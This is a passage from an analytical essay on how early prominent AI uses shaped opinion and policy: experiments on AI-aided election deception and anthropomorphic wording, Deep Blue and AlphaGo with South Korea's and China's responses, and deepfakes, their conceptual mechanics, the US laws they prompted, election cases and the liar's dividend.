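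The proposal that participants supported had almost nothing to do with elections. A halt to powerful AI would also stop work on medicine, translation and other uses, and would do little about a campaign that already had the software for making fakes. This closely resembles the distortion that the claim predicts, in which one use leads people to favour a rule that covers all the others. But the opinion was already common, since 29 per cent of Americans wanted the halt without having read anything, more than three times the increase that came from reading about deception.

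People did not blame the politicians. The experiment found no significant change in how favourably people saw the parties or how fair they thought elections were. A third study tested this directly on 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some of whom read that candidates of one party or the other had used AI to deceive. Participants disapproved of the deception even when their own side was responsible, but their opinion of the party did not fall. Support for halting AI rose, and among Democrats the rise was significant whichever party had deceived.

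Manoli and colleagues had found something similar in their second experiment, where people judged the individual AI less harshly than the human but thought worse of AIs in general. In both cases people thought less of a whole category because of what one member or one user had done. If this happens outside experiments, it affects the kind of rule that follows. Voters who blame a party will want penalties for deceptive campaigning, while those who blame AI will want restrictions on the technology, including for people who never deceived anybody. Reports about deepfakes could push opinion towards such restrictions, whatever effect deepfakes had on real elections.

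Jungherr and colleagues think that their short texts may understate the effect of real coverage, which is repeated and often comes with pictures. They may be right, but real coverage also competes with other stories, including stories about useful AI, whereas their participants answered immediately and without distractions. Agreeing with a halt in a survey also takes far less commitment than writing to a legislator or changing one's vote.

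### Substance and wording

A prominent use could affect people through the facts of the case or through the language journalists and companies use to describe it. Maas, in a review of comparisons for AI, gives language a large role, and critics have long complained that words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates" lead the public to overrate these systems.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the complaint between January and May 2026. They prepared seven or eight pages of reading from news articles, press releases and white papers, and wrote two versions of each passage. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A second pair of packets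 covered the recommendation systems that choose what people see on services such as YouTube and Netflix. A fifth packet, left in its original words, warned of catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons.

Nine hundred Americans took part, and 815 remained after the researchers removed those who did badly on a reading test. Before and after reading, each person answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, how far testing can make AI safe, and whether AI is good for society.

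The human-like wording made little or no difference. To measure this, the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}.$$

Unlike an ordinary significance test, this analysis can give positive evidence of no effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the packets on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. They add that small effects could still build up over years of exposure, which they did not test.

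The warnings changed people's minds on some questions. Participants became more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change, which leaves very little doubt that their answers moved. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. For someone who had thought change and no change equally likely, a factor of 37 means a probability of about 97 per cent that there was a real change.

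These results are weaker than they look, because only 97 people read the warnings, and the researchers compared their answers before and after without a comparison group. The questions about testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the change. The result on society is more trustworthy because that question was the same both times. Answers about replacing workers stayed about the same, and those about losing control of AI were inconclusive, although one might expect such warnings to raise that concern.

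Hou and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the view that opinion of a technology depends mostly on labels and metaphors. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that prominent uses shape opinion, since reports on different uses differ in their facts as well as their vocabulary. In these experiments, the framings that changed opinion differed mostly in which facts or dangers they told people about.

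An experiment on factory robots supports this, and hints at how an unfavourable story affects the way people respond to good news. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), 1,150 people in Germany each read one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. Each article presented the robots' effect on safety, jobs or workers' autonomy as either favourable or unfavourable. Participants then rated the risks, benefits and overall value of such robots in general, and the article they had read influenced all of these ratings.

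The articles also changed how the ratings fitted together. After a positive article, people's view of the robots' value was roughly

$$V = -0.52R + 0.45B,$$

where *R* is the risk they saw and *B* the benefit. After a negative one it was roughly

$$V = -0.69R + 0.63B - 0.32RB.$$

The last term means that the more risk a person saw, the less the benefits counted. If the scales are in standard deviations, as is usual for such coefficients, then one standard deviation more benefit added 0.63 − 0.32 = 0.31 for someone who saw one standard deviation more risk than average, and 0.63 + 0.32 = 0.95 for someone who saw one standard deviation less. After the positive article, it added 0.45 for both.

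People alarmed by something they have read about a technology may give less weight to later evidence that it is useful, which would let an early bad example keep shaping opinion after the news coverage ends. But Brauner and colleagues asked about risk, benefit and value together, just after the reading, so their formulas describe how the answers were related and don't show how people would respond to later good news. People who see great risk in robots may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

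### Order and time in the AI experiments

Jungherr and colleagues came closest to varying which use of AI people encounter first, by randomly assigning participants to read about deception, campaign operations or voter outreach. But by June 2024 ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half, and nearly everyone in the sample must have already heard something about AI. This is even more true of Hou and colleagues' participants in 2026.

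Earlier exposure can distort the results in either direction. If someone has already read a dozen articles about deepfakes, one more may add nothing, and deepfakes will seem to have no effect on opinion even though the earlier articles had already changed it. Experiments are also better at detecting changes in easily moved opinions, which tend to change back. The nine-point effect that Jungherr and colleagues found might have disappeared a week later.

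The researchers did not question participants again, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. Manoli, Hou and Brauner, each with colleagues, also took their measurements in the same session as the reading. None of these studies varied the order in which people saw several uses of AI. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that one case can immediately colour judgement of a wider category, but they give no evidence that the first case has more influence than later ones or that its influence lasts for weeks. The best evidence on order and duration is still Chong and Druckman's work on politics, which suggests that the influence fades for most people.

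A better experiment could take an AI capability that few people had heard of and randomly assign participants to read first about a harmful use or a helpful one. A week or two later, each participant would read about the other use. After another month, the researchers would ask participants what the capability is for, what could go wrong with it and which rules it needs. Both groups would by then have read the same things, so any remaining difference between them could be attributed to the reading order.

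Experiments on first impressions need an AI capability that participants haven't heard of, which is hard to find because a use striking enough to be worth testing is usually in the news before psychologists can study it. Polls that happened to run both before and after ChatGPT's release captured a real first encounter, but they have no comparison group of people who never heard of ChatGPT.

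## Chess and Go: Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Before ChatGPT, AI twice made front pages around the world by winning at a board game. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in Seoul. Governments apparently did nothing in response to Deep Blue's win, but two days after AlphaGo's, South Korea announced a trillion won in funding for AI.

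### Why chess

Chess stood for intelligence long before any computer could play it. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a person hidden inside. It toured for 84 years and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) argues that the machine fascinated people because Europeans regarded chess as the height of human reasoning, and a machine that played it well seemed to blur the line between people and things.

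The founders of AI adopted this view. The Computer History Museum traces it to a tradition in Western philosophy that ranked logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social abilities. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

Chess was also convenient because it has exact rules and because players had long recorded their games in a notation that programmers could easily feed to a computer. Numerical ratings let chess researchers show that their programs kept improving, while researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable evidence of progress. Such evidence was useful after the Lighthill Report, a hostile British review, had helped to cut funding for AI.

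By 1997, then, people already had an idea of what a victory at chess would mean, and Deep Blue didn't have to supply one.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In principle a computer could play perfect chess by listing every possible continuation and working backwards from the results. But a typical game has about 84 turns with some 38 legal moves at each, which makes

$$38^{84} \approx 10^{133}$$

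possible games. Programs therefore look a limited number of turns ahead and give a score to each position they reach.

The standard method, called minimax, assumes that each side does what is best for itself. If *V* is the score of a position from White's point of view, and it is White's turn, then

$$V = \max_{\text{White's moves}} \; \min_{\text{Black's replies}} V(\text{position that results}).$$

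Suppose White has two moves to choose from. Black can answer the first in ways that lead to scores of +1 or 0, and the second in ways that lead to −2 or +5. White should play the first, because Black would answer the second with the reply worth −2. Once the program has found the −2, it can save time by ignoring Black's other replies to that move, since White already has something better.

A simple chess program scores a position by counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Deep Blue's score used thousands of features of a position, and its engineers set most of the weights by hand. The rest of its strength came from speed, with 480 specialised chips that examined 200 million positions a second. It looked six to eight moves ahead on average. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

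Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. In the rematch, he and Deep Blue each won one of the first five games and drew the other three. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* places the final game in a small television studio 35 floors up a Manhattan skyscraper, and notes that Kasparov had never lost an official match. He resigned after 19 moves.

Some AI researchers were unimpressed. Minimax was easy to program and improved with faster chips, and Ensmenger writes that by the 1970s it had displaced nearly all work on programs that picked out promising moves as people do. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. This is a fairly clear case of path dependence, but it took place within the research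 field, much as the path dependence in the Navy's choice of reactor took place among engineers.

### Overtaken, or only calculating

*Newsweek* put the 1997 match on its cover with the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". The computer scientist Monty Newborn ranked the result with the first flight and the moon landing. People who saw the match this way believed that machines had surpassed the human mind at its best game.

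Others concluded that the machine had only calculated. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When that turned out to be wrong, he changed his mind about chess: "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now thought it possible to play without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. The quotation comes from a 1996 newspaper article, written after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, although Ensmenger presents it as a reaction to the 1997 victory. The idea that the machine only calculated was therefore circulating before that victory.

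In 1950, Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, predicted that a successful chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". Many narrowed the meaning, and people have done so often enough since that researchers call it the "AI effect". Once a machine can do a task, people stop treating the task as a sign of intelligence.

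I think most of the critics in Deep Blue's case had a fair point, because they were correcting a bad inference, though this can look like moving the goalposts.

Like the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people had judged Deep Blue as if it were a person and assumed that it had comparable abilities in other areas. But Deep Blue could only play chess. IBM took the machine apart after the match, and some observers described it as a device for playing chess against Garry Kasparov. The AI effect misleads people only when they dismiss a method that carries over to other tasks.

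### How long the idea lasted

There is little evidence on whether people kept thinking of AI as fast calculation, and most of it comes from the press. An undated essay excerpted in ArtsJournal's *How Teaching Machines To Play Chess Cracked The Code To Artificial Intelligence* credits the field's success to the "inhuman speed" of computers, which it says reproduce the results of thought without thinking. Its examples include medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, so the writer was applying the lesson from chess to very different fields. Korea Exposé suggests that before 2016, people in South Korea pictured AI as something that gathered data at breakneck speed, or as the disembodied voice in the film *Her*. Lee Sedol also thought before his 2016 match that AlphaGo worked by "probability calculation".

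Lee Sedol played AlphaGo in 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Lee and the Korean public could have got the idea that computers merely compute from using pocket calculators, and the idea is much older than 1997. The chess match probably confirmed it for many people, but showing that the match created it would require polls from before and after.

### How AlphaGo differed

Deep Blue's method was impractical for Go. Players place identical stones on a 19 by 19 grid, with around 250 legal moves at a typical turn. Looking four turns ahead means considering about 2 million positions in chess and about 4 billion in Go. Nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring Go positions either, because a stone's value depends on the pattern around it. As late as 2011, Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs.

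DeepMind replaced the handwritten score with neural networks, programs that engineers train by adjusting millions of numbers until the output fits a set of examples. One network learned from some 30 million positions in human games to predict a strong player's next move. DeepMind then had a copy of it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it to favour moves that led to wins. The company used games from this self-play to train another network to estimate who would win from a given position.

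AlphaGo still searched ahead, but far more selectively. At each step it explored the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

where *Q* is how well the move has turned out in the search so far, *P* is the predicted chance that a strong human would play it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. At first this follows human habit. Later, unlikely moves get a turn. After 10,000 tries, an untried move with a *P* of one in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.01*c*, about the same as a move with a *P* of one in ten that the search has already tried 1,000 times.

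Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators thought no human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol, and that the engineers put the chance of a human doing so at one in 10,000. Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer. He lost the game, and later the match by four games to one. He also stopped believing that the program only calculated, saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." A DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo a very simple program, and Dean, who teaches its method at Cornell, broadly agrees.

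Deep Blue was a dead end, but that was a poor guide to AlphaGo's prospects, whether or not move 37 was creative. Engineers had written Deep Blue's method of evaluating positions specifically for chess, whereas AlphaGo learned its method through training, which DeepMind could repeat on other problems. In 2017 its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi entirely from self-play. Even before the Seoul match, according to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016), DeepMind's scientists expected similar programs to improve phone assistants and medical diagnosis.

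### What the match left in South Korea

For the South Korean public, AlphaGo was close to a true first encounter with AI. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credit the match with making "artificial intelligence" and "fourth industrial revolution" widely known terms. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* describes a nation in shock, citing a headline about AI's "horrifying evolution" and a Go correspondent's recollection that many people drank that night. According to Korea Exposé, AI had become personal because it had imitated and then defeated one of the country's brightest minds.

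Ten years later the match is still a reference point. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, lost a game to the program KataGo in July 2026, *Ten Years After Lee Sedol* (Lee Bok-jin, 2026) presented the loss as another failure to get past the same wall. *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon Ji-an, 2026) recounts Lee Sedol telling an audience that summer that he too had lost his job to AI and that there was no need to panic. In October, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) revisited Lee Sedol's "unemployed" life. Such articles would appear in an anniversary year anyway, so they show that Koreans remember the match but not that they still judge AI by it.

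### A trillion won in two days

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye held what HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* calls a "hastily-arranged" meeting and described AlphaGo as a wake-up call. The government promised to spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI by 2020. Samsung, LG, Hyundai, Naver and two telephone companies agreed to join a new research centre.

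Officials had begun planning before the match ended. On 14 March, China News Service's *AlphaGo Victory Has Big Impact* (2016) described a new five-person AI team at South Korea's science ministry, which intended to publish a large plan for the industry in April. The article attributes the team to AlphaGo's first three wins, but a plan that was due within weeks and included a research institute probably took more than a week to prepare. In February, a government-funded institute had already published Kim, Ahn and Chu's *AlphaGo's Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which explained the program to Korean readers. The match seems to have brought the announcement forward by some weeks and made it much bigger news.

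The sum was also less impressive than it sounded. Lee Dong-wook, in *A Study on Setting Investment Priorities in Intelligent Information*, worked out what the government would have spent on AI research without the pledge. It was spending 135.2 billion won in 2016, and on the existing trend the total for 2016 to 2020 would have been 744.1 billion. The new money was therefore

$$1{,}000 - 744.1 \approx 256 \text{ billion won},$$

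or about a quarter of the headline figure. Ministries and companies competed for it, and some put an AI label on projects they already had. In August the government went further and announced a 768 billion won AI project, though it is unclear how much of that overlapped with the March pledge.

According to Lee Dong-wook, machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won in 2016, about 2 per cent of the total, while brain science received 47.6 billion. The experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important of the core AI technologies and wanted more of the new money to go there. If AlphaGo drew officials' attention to machine learning, it pushed them in the direction these experts favoured.

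The government's plans also went beyond anything resembling Go. In May it added the "intelligence information industry" to its national technology strategy, and ETNews lists plans for language, vision and medical systems. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a broader blueprint on AI's effects on the economy and society, which the government published in December. By March 2026 the government planned to invest ten trillion won in AI that year alone, partly to foster a Korean equivalent of the chip company Nvidia, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*.

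### China's "Sputnik moment"

Many writers have called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment, comparing it to the Soviet launch of the first satellite in 1957, which shocked the United States into spending heavily on research. They claim that AlphaGo's victories led to the plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published on 20 July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre for AI by 2030, with a domestic industry worth almost $150 billion, as Mozur (2017) reported in the *New York Times*.

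The early evidence that AlphaGo's victories influenced China's AI ambitions comes from two unnamed professors. According to Quartz, they had advised the government and told the *Times* that the defeats played a role. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated their account, describing a Sputnik moment. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, cited the same professors when it wrote that the games had galvanised China's politicians. Later writers dropped the attribution, and they disagree about which match had this effect. The investor Kai-Fu Lee points to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player. Harvard's Belfer Center and the Council on Foreign Relations point to Lee Sedol's defeat the year before.

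The dates, several of which come from a list by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, help to sort this out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China's State Council issues its "Internet Plus" guidance |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol; South Korea announces its funding |
| April 2016 | Japan sets up a council on AI strategy |
| May 2016 | China issues a three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI |
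| December 2016 | A third White House report; South Korea's wider plan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China's national AI plan |

Kai-Fu Lee's account fits the timing badly. Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* quotes a *Times* article from the month of Ke Jie's defeat, in which two professors who had consulted on the plan said China was already preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative. The match may have added urgency in the last two months of preparation. Officials evidently disliked the match, since they blocked live coverage of it.

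The 2016 match is a better candidate, but China had started working on AI policy before then. The *"Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action Implementation Plan*, released in May 2016, implemented guidance from 2015. It called for computing clusters for deep learning (the kind of machine learning AlphaGo used) and a market worth on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018. The 2017 plan was far more ambitious, so something happened between the two plans to raise China's ambitions.

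The Obama administration's three reports got more attention in China than in the United States, the specialist Elsa Kania recalls in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*. She says Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) and is also quoted there, says some Chinese policymakers thought the Americans were much further ahead in planning for AI. He adds that Chinese web searches jumped after the reports much as they had after the match. The 2017 plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), fits this account, since its drafters point to the AI strategies of the major developed countries as a reason to act.

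The match probably helped by making Chinese leaders and the public care about AI, and the American reports gave officials a rival's plan to answer. The Sputnik comparison makes the match sound like the whole cause. The comparison was also convenient for Americans who wanted their own government to spend more, because it had done so after Sputnik.

### Why one match moved governments

Ensmenger's account of Deep Blue's aftermath covers only researchers and critics, not governments. The US government had little reason to react, since an American company had won. Russia's champion had lost, but the Cold War was over and the Russian government had more pressing problems. IBM was no longer developing a chess machine, and experts would have told anyone who asked that Deep Blue's method was of little use elsewhere.

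AlphaGo differed on nearly all these points. A foreign company's program had beaten top players from South Korea, and then China, at a game that both countries regard as part of their culture. The method had other uses, and large companies were already investing in it. Both governments also had officials working on AI plans, which they could expand or speed up when the public became interested.

National embarrassment may matter less than it seems. Japan set up its strategy council a month after the Seoul match, though no Japanese champion had lost in it, and the United States, where few people play Go, published three reports by the end of the year. Technology companies had by then bought about 140 AI start-ups in five years, which was reason enough for a government to pay attention. Without AlphaGo, South Korea would probably have announced a smaller sum in April 2016, and China would still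 have had some national AI plan by about 2018.

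## Deepfakes: sexual images, elections and the laws that followed

The term "deepfakes", which covers faked sound recordings as well as pictures and video, comes from an anonymous Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" and opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017. Its members used AI software to put the faces of famous women, most of them actresses, into pornographic videos. Within two years, American politicians were talking about deepfakes mainly as a threat to elections. The public therefore came to associate the technology with two uses, and lawmakers wrote separate laws for each.

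### The Reddit forum

Researchers had been altering faces on film for twenty years by then. A 1997 system called Video Rewrite matched a speaker's lips to a new soundtrack, and in 2017 a university team did the same with Barack Obama, far more convincingly. Few people outside the field noticed. In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard published the first in-depth article about the Reddit user, as its reporter recalls in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. By mid-January forum members had released FakeApp, a program for people who could not write code.

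Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, too late to stop the software from spreading. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, found 20 websites and forums where people helped each other make deepfakes. The 13 that disclosed their membership had almost 96,000 members in total. Some hobbyists made harmless videos, such as a long series that put Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in, but the whole technique took its name from the pornography.

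### How the fakes are made

The original face-swapping software used an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from that list. The part that squeezes is the encoder, *E*, and the part that rebuilds is the decoder, *D*. To swap person B's face onto person A's body, the software trained one encoder on pictures of both people, but gave each of them a separate decoder. Training adjusted all three parts until

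$$D_A(E(a)) \approx a \quad\text{and}\quad D_B(E(b)) \approx b$$

for every picture *a* of the first person and *b* of the second. Because both people shared the encoder, its numbers came to describe what their pictures had in common, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the lighting. The decoders supplied what was particular to each face. The trick was then to pass a frame of A through the wrong decoder:

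$$\text{fake frame} = D_B(E(a)),$$

which gave B's face with A's pose and expression.

The software had to be trained separately on hundreds of pictures of each victim. One commercial service in 2019 asked for 250 photographs and took two days. The need for so many pictures helps to explain why 99 per cent of the people in the pornographic deepfakes that Ajder and colleagues analysed worked in entertainment. Actresses and singers had hours of clear footage online, unlike most people.

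Most current image generators are diffusion models. Engineers take an enormous number of captioned pictures and blur each one with random noise,

$$x = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ runs from 1 (a clean picture) down to 0 (nothing but noise). The model learns to estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, following a written request. Many models can also start from a photograph that the user supplies and change only what the request mentions.

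Such a model has already learned what people, clothes and bodies look like, so it needs no training on the victim, and a single photograph from a school website is enough. The same product can also restore an old family picture, so legislators can no longer ban the harmful tool without deciding what to do about its ordinary uses.

### Obama, Pelosi and Congress

In April 2018 BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele released a video in which Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Peele then appeared beside Obama and explained the trick. The video was a warning about political deception and probably the first deepfake many Americans watched. That September three members of the House of Representatives asked the director of national intelligence to report on deepfakes as a threat to national security.

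The best-known political fake of 2019 was a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, which began to circulate on 23 May. It was not a deepfake. Someone had slowed down a recording, which any editing program can do, so that she seemed to slur her words. By the end of July it had over 6.3 million views on Twitter. Three weeks after the video appeared, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes and manipulated media, at which the chairman warned about the 2020 election. The committee's subject was national security, but one witness, the law professor Danielle Citron, described the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies had spread a pornographic fake of her.

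Deeptrace's count came out that autumn. Ajder and colleagues had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December. Of these, 13,254 were on nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 on mainstream pornography sites, so the pornographic share was

$$\frac{13{,}254 + 802}{14{,}678} \approx 96\%.$$

All the people in the pornographic videos analysed were women. On fourteen YouTube channels that published other kinds of deepfake, 12 per cent of the subjects were politicians. If that proportion held for all 622 non-pornographic videos, about 75 of them showed politicians, or one in two hundred of all the deepfakes counted. Most of those 75 were probably jokes.

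The researchers counted everything on the dedicated pornography sites, including some videos that may have been made without AI, but on YouTube they counted only channels that specialised in deepfakes. They also searched in English and would have missed any fake that nobody had recognised. Correcting for this might lower the 96 per cent share for pornography somewhat, but it could hardly reverse the proportions. Henry Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that "a lot of people are forgetting" the pornography because the debate was all about politics and fraud.

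The first prominent use was therefore a fair guide to what people did with the technology, but politicians were worrying about political fakes instead. Russia had just interfered in the 2016 election, and one well-timed fake could in theory do more damage than many obscure ones. Members of Congress could also easily imagine themselves as the victims of a faked speech.

### Four laws in 2019

Virginia, California and Texas passed the first American laws on deepfakes. Tech Brew (2019) reported on Virginia's and California's, and Texas passed its law that summer.

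| Law | Target | What it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Sexual images | Sharing a fake nude or sexual image in order to coerce, harass or intimidate | Up to a year in jail |
| Texas | Elections | Publishing a deceptive "deep fake video" within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or sway the result | Up to a year in jail |
| California, first law | Sexual images | Making or sharing a sexual deepfake without the person's consent | The victim can sue |
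| California, second law | Elections | Spreading deceptive images, video or sound of a candidate within 60 days of an election | The candidate can sue |

Each law reflected the example that prompted it. Virginia added fakes to its existing ban on "revenge porn", which legislators had written with vengeful former partners in mind. The ban required malice towards the victim, and a fan who made fake videos of an actress for other fans could claim he had none. Texas's law covered only video, so it did not apply to a forged recording of a candidate's voice.

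California's two laws came closest to separating the two harms. A clear label stating that the recording was manipulated made it legal under the election law but was no defence under the law on sexual deepfakes. Legislators evidently did not see deepfakes only as a form of deception. A fake speech does not harm a voter who knows it is fake, but a fake pornographic video harms the woman in it whether or not viewers believe it.

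None of the four laws applied to film dubbing, special effects or medical uses. The Reddit forum's reputation did not lead to a general ban on synthetic video, at least in the United States.

### The election laws in court

Few states followed Texas and California until 2023, when image generators and voice cloning had become cheap. By the 2024 election about twenty states had laws on election deepfakes.

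In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which a cloned version of her voice called itself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it without saying that it was a parody, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promised to make such videos illegal. One of the laws Newsom signed that September extended the period in which deceptive election media were unlawful to 120 days before the vote, and in some cases 60 days after it, and let almost anyone who saw them sue. It allowed satire that carried a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video, but Kohls said the label would have filled the whole screen.

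Kohls sued the same day, and on 2 October a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of that law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. American law generally favors answering political lies with more speech, and other people can reply to a false video about a candidate. Mendez also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields websites from liability and that Congress wrote with bulletin boards in mind.

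Minnesota's law fared better at first. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it, partly because Kohls's videos were such obvious parodies that the law did not threaten him, and partly because his fellow plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. (The state's expert witness on AI and deception had used a chatbot to help draft his statement, which cited articles that did not exist. The judge threw the statement out.)

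In principle, laws against sexual deepfakes are easier to defend in court. The supreme courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana had already upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures without consent, reasoning that the bans protect privacy. Arguing back does not remedy a fake nude, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the image is real. Fear of election deception therefore produced the laws that were weakest in court. California's second attempt at an election law, which followed a single famous parody, was broader than its first and more vulnerable to legal challenge.

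### Counting election fakes

In September 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 57 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the presidential candidates. More than sixty countries held national elections that year, so the year was a good test of that fear.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the year's elections, collected by the magazine *Wired*, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out his messages, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid arrest. In most of the deceptive cases, an actor, an impressionist or ordinary editing software could have produced much the same thing cheaply without AI.

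Other counts were also low. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found AI in about 6 per cent of roughly a thousand false claims about the US election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation that its fact-checkers rated on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and none of these counts could include fakes that nobody detected or that circulated in private messages. Even a small number of fakes could have had a large effect.

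Two cases come closest to what people had feared. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. His party came second, by about five points. Polls had been moving before the recording, and there is no way to tell how many votes he lost because of it. In January 2024 thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the audio. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate.

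Both were sound recordings, although legislators and journalists had mostly imagined video.

In October 2025, Ireland had the most direct test of whether a deepfake could swing an election. Three days before the presidential vote, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly, the favourite, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it within hours and won with 63 per cent of the vote. A fake released on the last evening of a tight race might change the result. But by the time of the Irish vote, people had feared this for seven years, and no deepfake had clearly decided an election.

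Deepfakes did reach women in politics, but they were of the older, sexual kind. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the parliament's women. That total includes many weaker traces, such as pages that pair a politician's portrait with a link to an undressing tool. Eight members, all women, appeared in sexual fakes that were online at the time, or about one woman in 35.

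### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake. Citron and another law professor, Robert Chesney, called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

Examples appeared within months. At the end of 2018, the government of Gabon released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight after a stroke. He looked odd, and a rival politician called the video a deepfake. Soldiers who attempted a coup a week later also said the video was strange. In Malaysia in June 2019, supporters of a minister said that a sex tape apparently showing him was a deepfake. According to Ajder and colleagues, experts found no sign of manipulation in either video. The Gabon case doesn't quite fit the liar's dividend, because the doubters were mistaken rather than lying and the government gained nothing from their doubts.

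If every politician caught on tape denies it, guilty or innocent, voters learn nothing from the denial. The chance that the tape is fake is then just the share of such tapes that are fake. A voter who thinks that share is 1 per cent will ignore the denial, while one who thinks it is 30 per cent will hesitate. Anything that makes fakes seem more common than they are, including well-meant warnings, therefore increases the dividend by making false denials more effective.

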